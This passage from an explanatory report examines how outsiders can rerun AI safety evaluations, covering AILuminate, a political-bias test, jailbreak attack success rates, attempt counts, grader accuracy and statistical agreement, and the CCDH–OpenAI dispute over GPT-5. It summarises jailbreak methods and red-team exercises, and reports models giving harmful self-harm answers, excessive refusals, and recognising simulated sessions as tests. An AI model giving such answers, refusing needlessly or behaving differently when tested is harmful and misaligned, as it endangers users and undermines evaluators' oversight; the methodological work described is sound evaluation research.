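MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. According to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), three main suppliers wrote the prompts for version 1.0 to a specification covering 12 categories of harm. Some prompts imitate naive users who ask for something harmful outright, and others imitate users who know a little about safety measures and add a misleading excuse. Each test item is a single prompt with a single answer. Because the suppliers worked to a specification instead of collecting one model's failures, the set has no obvious bias against a particular baseline.

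MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category. One set is for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other secret for official tests. It also holds other prompts in reserve and can rotate them into the official set to check whether developers have tuned their systems to the old ones. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four ways to run the benchmark.

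| Test | Prompts | Grader | Results publishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open-source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open-source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private grader | No |
| Official | 12,000, secret | MLCommons' private grader | Yes |

Only MLCommons can rerun an official test. Outsiders can come closest with the online practice test, which uses the same grader on different prompts from the same pool. It replicates the official test very well. For a system that gives unsafe answers to 5% of prompts, chance would rarely make its score and the official score differ by more than about 0.6 percentage points. The demo is less precise, with a margin of about 1.2 points overall, and its open-source grader may apply a different standard.

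MLCommons describes the public demo prompts as a 10% sample of the official test, but Ghosh and colleagues write that they are 10% of the practice set. If MLCommons' description is right, developers can train on a tenth of the official test. The practice set is the more likely source, because MLCommons also lists the official prompts as confidential.

Apart from the top grade, an AILuminate grade depends on how a system's rate of unsafe answers compares with that of a reference based on two small open models. The grade alone does not show a mitigation's effect, which would require someone to submit the unmitigated model as well. MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark does compare each system's ordinary score with its score under attack, but MLCommons keeps the attacks secret and the results anonymous, so an outsider does not know which attacks to run or which model to test.

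### Political even-handedness: a test released in full

In November 2025, Anthropic released a complete test of political bias, a subject where the prompts are fairly harmless. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as arguments for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. The pairs cover nine types of task and 150 topics, mostly from US politics, and each conversation consists of one prompt and one answer. The main score is the share of pairs in which the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates the two answers as similarly helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

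The repository, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, contains all the pairs, the list of topics and the grader's instructions, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Anthropic also published the system prompt it used for Claude and the main settings for each model. An outsider can therefore rerun the test as long as the models and the grader remain available. The scores may not match exactly, and Anthropic warns that they may vary by more than the range its confidence intervals cover.

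The repository's description lists no model answers or scores for individual pairs, so outsiders can't re-analyse the original run. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected one of Sonnet 4.5's results, the share of answers that acknowledged opposing views, from 28% to 35%. A rerun might have shown that 28% was too low, but outsiders would have needed the original answers and grades to find the mistake.

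Anthropic compared finished products, and its published scores for Claude all include the system prompt. API customers can leave that prompt out, so an outsider could make their own mitigation comparison by running the 1,350 pairs with and without it. Anthropic believes system prompts can appreciably affect even-handedness, and this comparison would measure how large the effect is for Claude's prompt.

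Full release makes the test less reliable for newer models, because developers of models trained since November 2025 could have included the public pairs in their training data, deliberately or by accident. In 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. A researcher can check whether a model has learnt the public pairs by writing new pairs for the same nine tasks on topics missing from Anthropic's list. If a newer model does much worse on the new pairs than on the public ones, and an older model does not, the newer model has probably learnt the public pairs.

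## Matching the running conditions and the grading

An outsider who has both versions of the phishing model and all 200 prompts can still get counts far from 60 and 12 if the running conditions or the grading differ from the developer's.

The two systems need the same settings, apart from the mitigation, or the difference between their results will partly reflect the settings. The outside researcher also needs the settings the developer used.

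### Ten settings to match

| Setting | How a mismatch can change the result |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | One product name can cover several versions that behave differently |
| System prompt | It may contain safety instructions, or encourage the model to comply |
| Filters | A blocked request counts as safe even if the model would have answered it |
| Reasoning effort | More reasoning before the answer can make a model safer or less safe |
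| Tools and surrounding software | A model without a working browser or command line may fail at a harmful task it was willing to attempt |
| Temperature | Higher values make unusual answers more common |
| Token limit | A low limit can cut off an answer before the harmful part |
| Number of attempts | Each extra attempt is another chance of a harmful answer |
| Attack budget | Attackers with more time, queries or computing power find more weaknesses |
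| Stopping rule | An attacker who gives up after ten refusals succeeds less often than one who carries on |

Filters and system prompts need care because either may be the mitigation under test. If the mitigation is a filter, only the filter should change. If it is safety training, the filters should be the same for both systems, and preferably off, because filters left on may block most harmful answers from either system and make the training look useless. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges a similar problem with monitoring the company's models at work, where safeguards that block actions limit what it can learn about how the models would behave without them.

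When a test involves an agent, the tools are the hardest part of the setup to copy. To rerun recorded coding sessions with a new model, OpenAI has a separate language model simulate the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and the original tool calls. Inconsistent responses can lead the tested model to identify the session as a test. An outside researcher who uses the same conversations but a different simulator is therefore running a somewhat different test.

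Developers can also change the test environment. After incidents during its own testing, Anthropic paused many evaluations that give models internet access, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. It also added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need a connection. Scores from before and after these changes may come from different set-ups, even if the prompts are identical.

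### Why the number of attempts matters so much

If each attempt at a prompt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 5% chance per attempt and ten attempts, that is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A developer that reports 5% from single attempts and an outsider who reports 40% from ten attempts may therefore have tested the same system.

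The number of attempts also changes how effective the mitigation appears. Suppose an attempt succeeds 30% of the time without the mitigation and 5% of the time with it.

| Attempts per prompt | Success without mitigation | Success with mitigation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 83% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% | 59% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.4% | less than 1% |

The mitigation still helps somewhat against a persistent attacker, who now needs 20 attempts on average instead of about three. But if a developer reports only the first row, readers can't tell how little the mitigation does to stop someone who can retry for free.

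The formula can't convert one developer's ten-attempt rate into another's single-attempt rate, because prompts differ in how often they succeed. An average success rate of 5% might mean that 5% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, in which case ten attempts still give 5%. If half the prompts work 10% of the time and the other half never work, the average is also 5%, but ten attempts give 33%. The researcher has to run the repeated attempts to measure the ten-attempt rate.

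Researchers can calculate different rates even from the same log of attempts. If attackers make ten attempts at each of 100 goals, one researcher may divide the number of successful attempts by 1,000, and another may count the goals reached at least once and divide by 100. Both might call the result an attack success rate, but if each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the first gets about 5% and the second about 40%.

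### When two attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison with this kind of mismatch, between two methods of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The developers of the newer method, Generation Exploitation, reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for the older Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The newer method sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt, and used a classifier to pick the one most likely to count as a success. The older method spent 500 steps refining a string of text to add to the prompt, then generated only one answer. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the extra attempts alone gave the newer method a large advantage.

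To find out what the 49 settings contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues generated 49 answers to each of 100 prompts under every setting, using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. With one answer per prompt, the success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a prompt as successful if any of its 49 answers was harmful, the rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to work, but gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none before, and 49 attempts were often enough for one to succeed. A rerun at the wrong temperature could therefore match a developer's single-attempt rate but produce a very different 49-attempt rate.

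In another experiment, the team sent 160 unmodified prompts from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer was graded as harmful. The earlier study had reported 31% for the same prompts with one attempt, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different graders, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Still, most of the sophisticated jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

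Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A larger sample would not make those two rates comparable. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

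To check the first condition, a researcher has to state what the rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a probabilistic threat model with three parts: the criteria for a successful attack, the range of harmful goals the prompts represent, and the attack conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. In a mitigation comparison, all three should be the same for both systems.

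When attackers adapt, a developer can match conditions in two ways. It can prepare attacks against the unmitigated comparison model and replay them on the mitigated system, or give attackers the same budget to break each system separately. Replayed attacks measure how well the mitigation stops methods people already use, while separate attacks measure how well it holds up against someone who knows it is there. The separate attacks will usually show a smaller benefit. A rerun has to use the same design as the original evaluation, but developers often don't report which one they chose.

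The second condition can fail because of the prompts or the grader. Some of the 160 "harmful" prompts were requests for tips on using adult dating apps or explanations of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. If a mitigation made a model refuse all ten, the attack success rate on them would fall to zero, but much of that drop would be a loss of usefulness.

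*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same distinction to separate decisions about attempts and aggregation from the grader's accuracy. When an outside researcher's rerun gives a different rate, it helps to check how each team counted attempts before attributing the difference to the grader, because improving the grader will not make a one-attempt rate agree with a 392-attempt rate.

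### When outsiders got different scores

Outside evaluators have repeated some developers' ability tests, and the results show how much the running conditions matter in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and compared its scores with the published ones. The largest gap was 2.8 percentage points, for Llama 4 Maverick (69.8% published, 67.0% in Epoch AI's test), and none of the eight differences was statistically significant.

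This is reassuring, though it doesn't rule out slight inflation. Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so it could reliably detect only gaps of several points. The published score for Mistral Large came from a third party the company had endorsed. For six of the other seven models, the developer reported a higher score than Epoch did, and across all seven the developers' scores were 1.1 points higher on average.

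The results for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR, were much further apart. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares two scores for the model informally known as Claude Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset of tasks. Anthropic measured 0.21, while METR had earlier measured 0.51. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24. The difference between Anthropic's and METR's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

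Stein-Perlman blames poor elicitation, meaning that Anthropic did not get the model's best performance. This is plausible because METR had shown a higher score was possible. But Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so part of the gap may come from differences in how the two organisations set up or scored the tasks. Researchers can't tell from the two totals alone how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

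Stein-Perlman gives two other examples. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

GPQA is close to a best case for reruns because anyone can get the questions, each has one correct answer, and the model needs no tools. RE-Bench is more like a safety test of an agent, where the surrounding software can determine whether the model completes the task. A mitigation comparison has another source of disagreement, because it requires judging whether answers are harmful, which neither benchmark does.

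Poor elicitation can distort a comparison between two systems, even when it lowers both scores by the same proportion. Suppose that with good tools, the unmitigated model completes 40% of a set of harmful tasks and the mitigated system completes 4%. If bad tools halve both rates, the relative reduction is still 90%, but the difference shrinks from 36 percentage points to 18. If the developer has tuned the tools for its finished product and uses them without retuning on a helpful-only snapshot, only the unmitigated rate may fall, and the mitigation will look less effective than it is. If testers work harder to get results from the unmitigated model than to break the mitigated one, the mitigation will look more effective than it is. Developers therefore need to describe how much effort they put into each system.

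### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI's models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its API so that the other could complete the tests. The exercise shows how hard it is to match running conditions, even for experienced testers with the other developer's cooperation. It did not measure the effect of any mitigation, because it compared different companies' models, all with their safety training in place.

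In its half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) switched on the Claude models' reasoning for most tests. In the other half, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) left it off in their main set of simulated conversations. "Claude Opus 4" therefore refers to different configurations in the two sets of results. The choice mattered, because the Claude models did better without reasoning in one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests.

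Differences between the companies' software also limited what each could test. OpenAI left out tests that used developer messages, because the two companies structure such instructions differently. Bowman and colleagues couldn't include o3-pro, because it was incompatible with the API that their tools supported best. They also couldn't use tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. Both companies said they were not attempting precise comparisons.

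The Anthropic team's main method would be difficult to rerun exactly. An automated agent, built on a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4, started from 250 seed prompts and held long, unscripted conversations with each model. The misuse scores combined about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 graded the conversations, usually with no indication of which model had produced them. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of seed prompts, but say that clear differences between models generally reflect real differences in behaviour. An outside researcher using different seed prompts could therefore hope to reproduce the ranking of the models, but not their scores.

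OpenAI's half used 60 forbidden questions from a version of StrongREJECT, each in about 20 jailbreak variations. An automated grader scored the answers, and the main result was the average score on the worst 10% of attempts. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, but after checking many of the errors by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from the grader.

In one example, a landlord asked what to tell prospective tenants in order to hide a dislike of families, old people and people with disabilities. Sonnet 4 refused to help with discrimination and then listed legitimate rental criteria, which the grader counted as a success. Opus 4 gave similar criteria and explained what the Fair Housing Act required, but did not open with a blunt refusal, and the grader counted this as a failure. Such grading errors affected every model but were more common for the two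 Claude models. OpenAI's conclusion is fairly credible because it favours a competitor.

The choice of measure probably made the problem worse. If a grader wrongly gives very bad scores to 5% of the answers, those mistakes make up half of the worst 10%. They would have had less effect on an average over all the answers.

### Rubrics, model graders and human raters

A grader needs a rubric, the written rules for deciding whether an answer is unsafe. Even the phishing test needs one, because the model might write a persuasive email but leave a blank where the link should go, explain how phishing works without writing an email, or refuse and then offer a "training example". Two careful graders with different rubrics could easily disagree about dozens of the 400 answers.

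The rubric also has to cover unhelpful answers. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to state exactly what counts as a pass or fail, and to treat excessive refusal as a failure, as harm is. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that scores refusals as passes, but it would fail a user in crisis who needed support. If the developer's rubric penalises such refusals and the outsider's rewards them, a rerun could show a decline where the developer found an improvement.

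The simplest automated graders search for phrases such as "I can't help with that". They take little compute and give the same result every time, but they miss refusals worded differently and may count an answer as a refusal when it apologises and then complies. Trained classifiers give each answer a score, so an outside researcher needs to know which classifier and threshold the developer used. Language models can apply a detailed rubric, but their grades depend on the exact model and instructions and may vary between runs. They may also give higher grades to answers from their own model family. A hosted grader, like a hosted baseline, can change or disappear.

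Human raters are slower and more expensive, and even experts disagree. In OpenAI's October 2025 tests of sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of ratings. If each rating had one right answer, and the clinicians were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have been right about 82–87% of the time. But some of the disagreement probably came from cases with no single right answer.

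Agreement rates can also overstate how reliable the raters are. Two people who each marked a random 80% of answers as acceptable would agree on about 68% of them without reading any. A developer that reports agreement should therefore also report the share of answers in each category. If experts agree with one another only three-quarters of the time, an outside researcher can't expect a replacement grader to match the original expert ratings much more often than that.

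### How grading errors distort the effect

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that it marks as unsafe, and specificity is the share of truly safe answers that it marks as safe. The rate it reports is then, on average:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The measured rate of unsafe answers includes both the unsafe answers the grader catches and its false alarms. Suppose a mitigation cuts the true rate from 50% to 1%, a 50-fold reduction, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90.

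| Specificity | Observed without mitigation | Observed with mitigation | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 46.5% | 3.87% | 12-fold |
| 0.99 | 45.5% | 1.89% | 24-fold |
| 1.00 | 45.0% | 0.90% | 50-fold |

Even a grader with a specificity of 0.97 hides three-quarters of the improvement. Nearly all the mitigated system's answers are safe, so a 3% false-alarm rate means that about 77% of the flagged answers are false alarms. Two researchers could grade the same file of answers with these two imperfect graders and report effects that differ by a factor of two.

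The difference in percentage points is much more stable. The true difference is 49 points, and the imperfect graders produce estimates of 42.6 and 43.6. Both rates should also be published so that readers can see when a large ratio depends on a very small rate that the grader can't measure well.

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, a researcher can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

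true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader for the invented phishing model had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, correcting for its errors would change the observed 60 and 12 unsafe answers to estimates of about 62 and 7. The reduction would then be 89% instead of 80%.

When the true rate is low, a small error in the estimated specificity can greatly change the corrected result. In the 50-fold example, if the true specificity is 0.97, a researcher who believes it is 0.975 would calculate a reduction of about 32-fold, while one who believes it is 0.965 would calculate about 116-fold. Measuring specificity to within even one percentage point would take human labels for about 1,100 safe answers. When the mitigated system's rate is close to the grader's false-alarm rate, having people read every flagged answer is usually better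 than relying on the correction.

These calculations assume that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers to 50% of attacks, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. If the second were the unmitigated model and the first the mitigated one, the developer would report a 23% reduction even though the mitigation had no effect.

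They also collect evidence from earlier research that graders make more errors in some conditions than in others. One team noticed that its graders often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. Another found that attack success rates fell as models wrote longer answers, possibly because the grader's accuracy changed with length. If so, a different token limit could affect the grading as well as the answers. Jailbreaks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may also produce confused answers that graders wrongly count as successes.

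Uneven grading errors are a particular risk in mitigation comparisons because a mitigation is supposed to change how the model answers. Training a model to redirect people politely instead of refusing may produce more false alarms, as with Opus 4 and the landlord, and make the training look less effective. Training that makes harmful answers vaguer or more euphemistic could look more effective, because the grader would miss more of those answers.

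Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each system. This requires people to label answers from both systems without knowing which system wrote each one. With only 400 phishing answers, they could label all of them. In a larger test, a small random sample would be enough to estimate specificity roughly, but it might contain almost no unsafe answers from the mitigated system. If 1% of that system's answers were unsafe, a sample of 200 would include about two, far too few to estimate sensitivity. The developer would have to label many more answers, or test the grader on unsafe answers written in the mitigated system's style.

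### What the reporting standards ask for

Few of these details reach the public unless developers publish them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories, along with examples of good reporting. It can help developers write a system card and outsiders judge one.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. All three came out before STREAM, so the comparison could show what developers disclosed without it, but not whether they would follow it. The paper also notes that several developers already share many details with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes. A few evaluators may therefore have access to settings missing from a system card.

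STREAM covers tests of what a model can do. To apply it to a mitigation comparison, a developer would need to fill in the relevant entries for each system and mark every difference between them. The developer would also need to report the grader's accuracy on each system's answers, since a single overall figure can hide the uneven errors described above.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. According to Ryan, the company recommends documenting test configurations so that others can reproduce the results independently, checking AI graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty. But the three steps it tells developers to prioritise are defining what they want to measure, validating the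 graders and reporting uncertainty. These would make the published number more trustworthy, but they do not include documenting the configuration, which an outsider needs most to rerun the test.

A list of settings may not show how the developer calculated the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers on jailbreaking often define attack success ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code. Researchers often can't repair a comparison afterwards unless they kept very detailed records. A log with one row for each attempt, giving the prompt's identifier, the system, the settings, the answer and the grade, would let an outsider recalculate the result per attempt or per prompt and try another grader. If the answers are too dangerous to publish, the developer could release only the other columns, which are enough to check how it counted attempts.

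## Deciding whether the rerun agrees with the published result

Even with the same settings and grader, a rerun of the phishing test will rarely return exactly 60 and 12. Before sending the first prompt, the researcher needs to write down how close the results must be to count as agreement. If the rerun gives 57 and 31, the developer can say that safety training still cuts unsafe answers, and a critic can say that the reduction has fallen from 80% to 46%. Both are right, and if the rule weren't already set, either could choose one that favours their side.

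The written plan also needs to specify the measure (percentage points here), the number of prompts and attempts, and how to handle errors and time-outs.

### Three criteria for agreement

The developer counted 60 unsafe answers out of 200 in one condition and 12 out of 200 in the other, so the effect is 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 16.8 to 31.2. (If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.) The table shows how four invented reruns fare under three possible criteria for agreement. The rerun's effect could be required to have the same direction as the published one, to have an interval that overlaps the published interval, or to differ from the published effect by less than a stated margin, here 8 points, a third of the published effect.

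| Unsafe answers in the rerun | Effect in points (95% interval) | Same direction | Intervals overlap | Gap from 24 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 and 14 of 200 | 21.5 (14.3 to 28.7) | Yes | Yes | 2.5, within margin |
| 57 and 31 of 200 | 13 (5.0 to 21.0) | Yes | Yes | 11, outside |
| 58 and 50 of 200 | 4 (−4.7 to 12.7) | Yes | No | 20, outside |
| 6 and 2 of 20 | 20 (−4.0 to 44.0) | Yes | Yes | 4, within margin |

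Checking only whether the rerun's effect has the same direction as the published one is a weak test. The rerun with 58 and 50 passes even though most of the effect is gone, and a mitigation that did nothing would pass about half the time. The test can also be too strict, because when the true effect is small, chance can reverse the direction in a good rerun.

Overlap between intervals is easier to achieve when the rerun is imprecise. The interval for the rerun with 20 prompts is so wide that it would overlap almost any published result. Two intervals can also overlap when the effects differ by more than chance would readily explain. For 57 and 31, the 95% interval for the difference between the effects runs from 0.3 to 21.7 points, which just excludes zero.

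A stricter version of this criterion requires the rerun's estimate to fall inside the published interval, but this fails a fair number of good reruns. If someone repeats an experiment at the same size with fresh prompts and nothing else has changed, the new estimate lands inside the first 95% interval only about 83% of the time. If the developer had used 20,000 prompts, the published interval would extend only 0.7 points either side of the estimate, so a rerun could fall outside it by an amount too small to matter.

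A margin is the best of the three because the researcher has to state how large a difference matters. Setting it at a third of the published effect is arbitrary. It would be better to base it on the decision that depends on the claim, for example on how much smaller the effect could be before the developer would want another safeguard. But a margin also misleads if the researcher applies it only to the estimates. The 20-prompt rerun is 4 points from the published effect, but the interval for that gap runs from −21 to 29. To show agreement, the whole interval has to fit inside the margin.

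### The interval for a difference between two rates

For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, measured on *n*₁ and *n*₂ separate prompts, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

In a test from October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that investigates online harms and campaigns against them, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in a report called *The Illusion of AI Safety*. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that CCDH's researchers sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%).

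The difference is 9.2 points. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to +22. The totals lean towards GPT-5 being worse, but are compatible with no difference or with GPT-5 being slightly better.

Landymore was more confident in a news article, *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, calling GPT-5 "demonstrably a step backwards". A year later, CCDH's chief executive told the New York City Council that OpenAI had claimed its new model was safer but CCDH's testing found worse results, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He was probably referring to this test.

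CCDH also found that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it concerns a different behaviour, so it doesn't make the difference in harmful answers any more certain.

### Why the same prompts call for a paired analysis

The formula assumes that the two models answered separate sets of prompts, but CCDH gave both models the same 120. Some prompts are more likely than others to draw a harmful answer from any model, and a paired analysis removes this shared variation by counting only the prompts on which the two models differed. If *b* prompts drew a harmful answer from GPT-5 alone and *c* from GPT-4o alone, the interval is:

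(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

From the totals, *b* − *c* must be 11, but *b* and *c* could each take many values.

| Harmful from GPT-4o only (*c*) | Harmful from GPT-5 only (*b*) | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 4.0 to 14.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.9 to 16.5 |
| 15 | 26 | −1.2 to 19.5 |
| 25 | 36 | −3.5 to 21.8 |

If the two models' harmful answers were unrelated, *c* would be about 25, and pairing would not narrow the interval. Two models from the same company probably fail on many of the same prompts, so the paired interval is probably narrower than −3 to +22. It would exclude zero only if *c* were about ten or less.

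Individual examples don't help much here. Landymore describes prompts that GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 answered, such as a request for a fictional suicide note addressed to parents. These all count towards *b*, but the calculation also needs the cases that went the other way. A list of 120 pairs of labels would be enough, and the harmful text wouldn't be needed.

The same holds for developers. If a system card gives only totals for two systems tested on the same prompts, outsiders have to use the unpaired formula, which usually makes the result look less certain than it is.

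### Repeated samples, related prompts and rates near zero

Sending each prompt many times produces a large sample that can contain less information than its size suggests. CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025), published two months before the GPT-5 comparison, describes such a test of GPT-4o. Researchers wrote 20 prompts for each of three invented 13-year-olds and sent each of the 60 prompts to the model's API 20 times. They labelled the answers by hand, and an answer counted as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. They classified 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) as harmful.

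If those were 1,200 independent answers, the margin of error would be 2.8 points. If the model responded to a given prompt in the same way every time, the researchers would in effect have 60 answers, with a margin of 12.6 points. Between these extremes, the effective sample size is:

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.5, CCDH's 1,200 answers would give about as much precision as 114 independent answers, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

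Which margin to use depends on the question. CCDH would need more prompts to estimate how GPT-4o would behave on other prompts from troubled teenagers, and more repetitions to estimate how it behaves on these 60. A rerun uses the same prompts, whereas the usual published interval also allows for chance in which prompts the developer chose. The rerun should therefore land closer to the original than that interval suggests, which is another reason not to use overlap as the criterion.

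Related prompts cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. A researcher learns little more from ten rewordings of one request for a phishing email than from a single version. The usual remedy is to group related prompts and treat each group as the unit of analysis. For example, the researcher can recalculate the effect many times on random draws of whole groups and see how much it varies.

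Failure rates near zero need a different method because the formulas above are unreliable there. If a system has no failures in 200 trials, they give a margin of error of zero, even though the system could still fail. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so 200 trials without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

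*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) recorded no unsafe answers from GPT-5 in 2,000 responses to plainly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The responses came from 20 prompts, each sent 100 times. For those 20 prompts, dividing 3 by 2,000 gives a reasonable upper limit of 0.15% on the rate of unsafe answers. But GPT-5 could still fail on as many as one in seven similar requests, because only 20 different prompts were tested.

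### OpenAI's reply to CCDH

CCDH's test appeared on 14 October 2025. In a statement quoted by Landymore, OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect improvements it had made to ChatGPT in early October, including an updated GPT-5 model, automatic routing of some conversations to safer models, and parental controls. It also said that CCDH had used the API instead of ChatGPT, which has more safeguards. Thirteen days after the test appeared, OpenAI published its claim that the October update had cut undesired responses by 65–80%.

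It would be easy to read CCDH's result as a failed rerun of that claim, but almost every entry differs.

| Entry | CCDH's test | OpenAI's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Newer system | GPT-5 before the October update | GPT-5 after the October update |
| Comparison model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of 15 August, or GPT-4o for the clinicians' ratings |
| Test set | 120 prompts on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse | Private conversations on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance |
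| Measure | Harmful content, as CCDH defines it | Responses short of OpenAI's desired behaviour |

Both results could be true, because GPT-5 may have been worse than GPT-4o in August and better than both earlier versions after the update. OpenAI's figures on self-harm weakly support this. The updated model gave 65% fewer undesired responses than the August version of GPT-5, but only 52% fewer than GPT-4o. If those percentages measured the same thing, GPT-4o would have failed about 27% less often than the August version. In CCDH's counts, the difference was 17%. The two organisations may therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest, though the comparison is rough because the 65% comes from production traffic and the 52% from clinicians' ratings.

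The definition of harm matters as much as the model version. In a related September 2025 test, described in CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers counted an answer as harmful if it gave instructions, encouragement or information that could enable self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder, or if it presented such behaviour as normal or positive. One of the answers they reported to OpenAI was a fictional goodbye note that ChatGPT had labelled as safe and educational. A grader working from OpenAI's policies might pass some such answers. With GPT-5, OpenAI had introduced safe-completion, which trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits instead of simply refusing.

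CCDH argued that safe-completion was less effective than the older refusals, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). CCDH compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, which differ in far more than their safety training, so its test can't isolate safe-completion as the cause. The test also doesn't rerun OpenAI's evidence for the method. In *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published with the launch of GPT-5 in August, OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an earlier reasoning model.

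OpenAI's point about dates is sound. Its point about the API is weaker, because researchers in the September test used an ordinary ChatGPT account registered to an invented 13-year-old and still got harmful answers from GPT-5. However, the test produced examples but no failure rate, so it can't show how much difference ChatGPT's extra safeguards made.

### How much other tests with similar prompts vary

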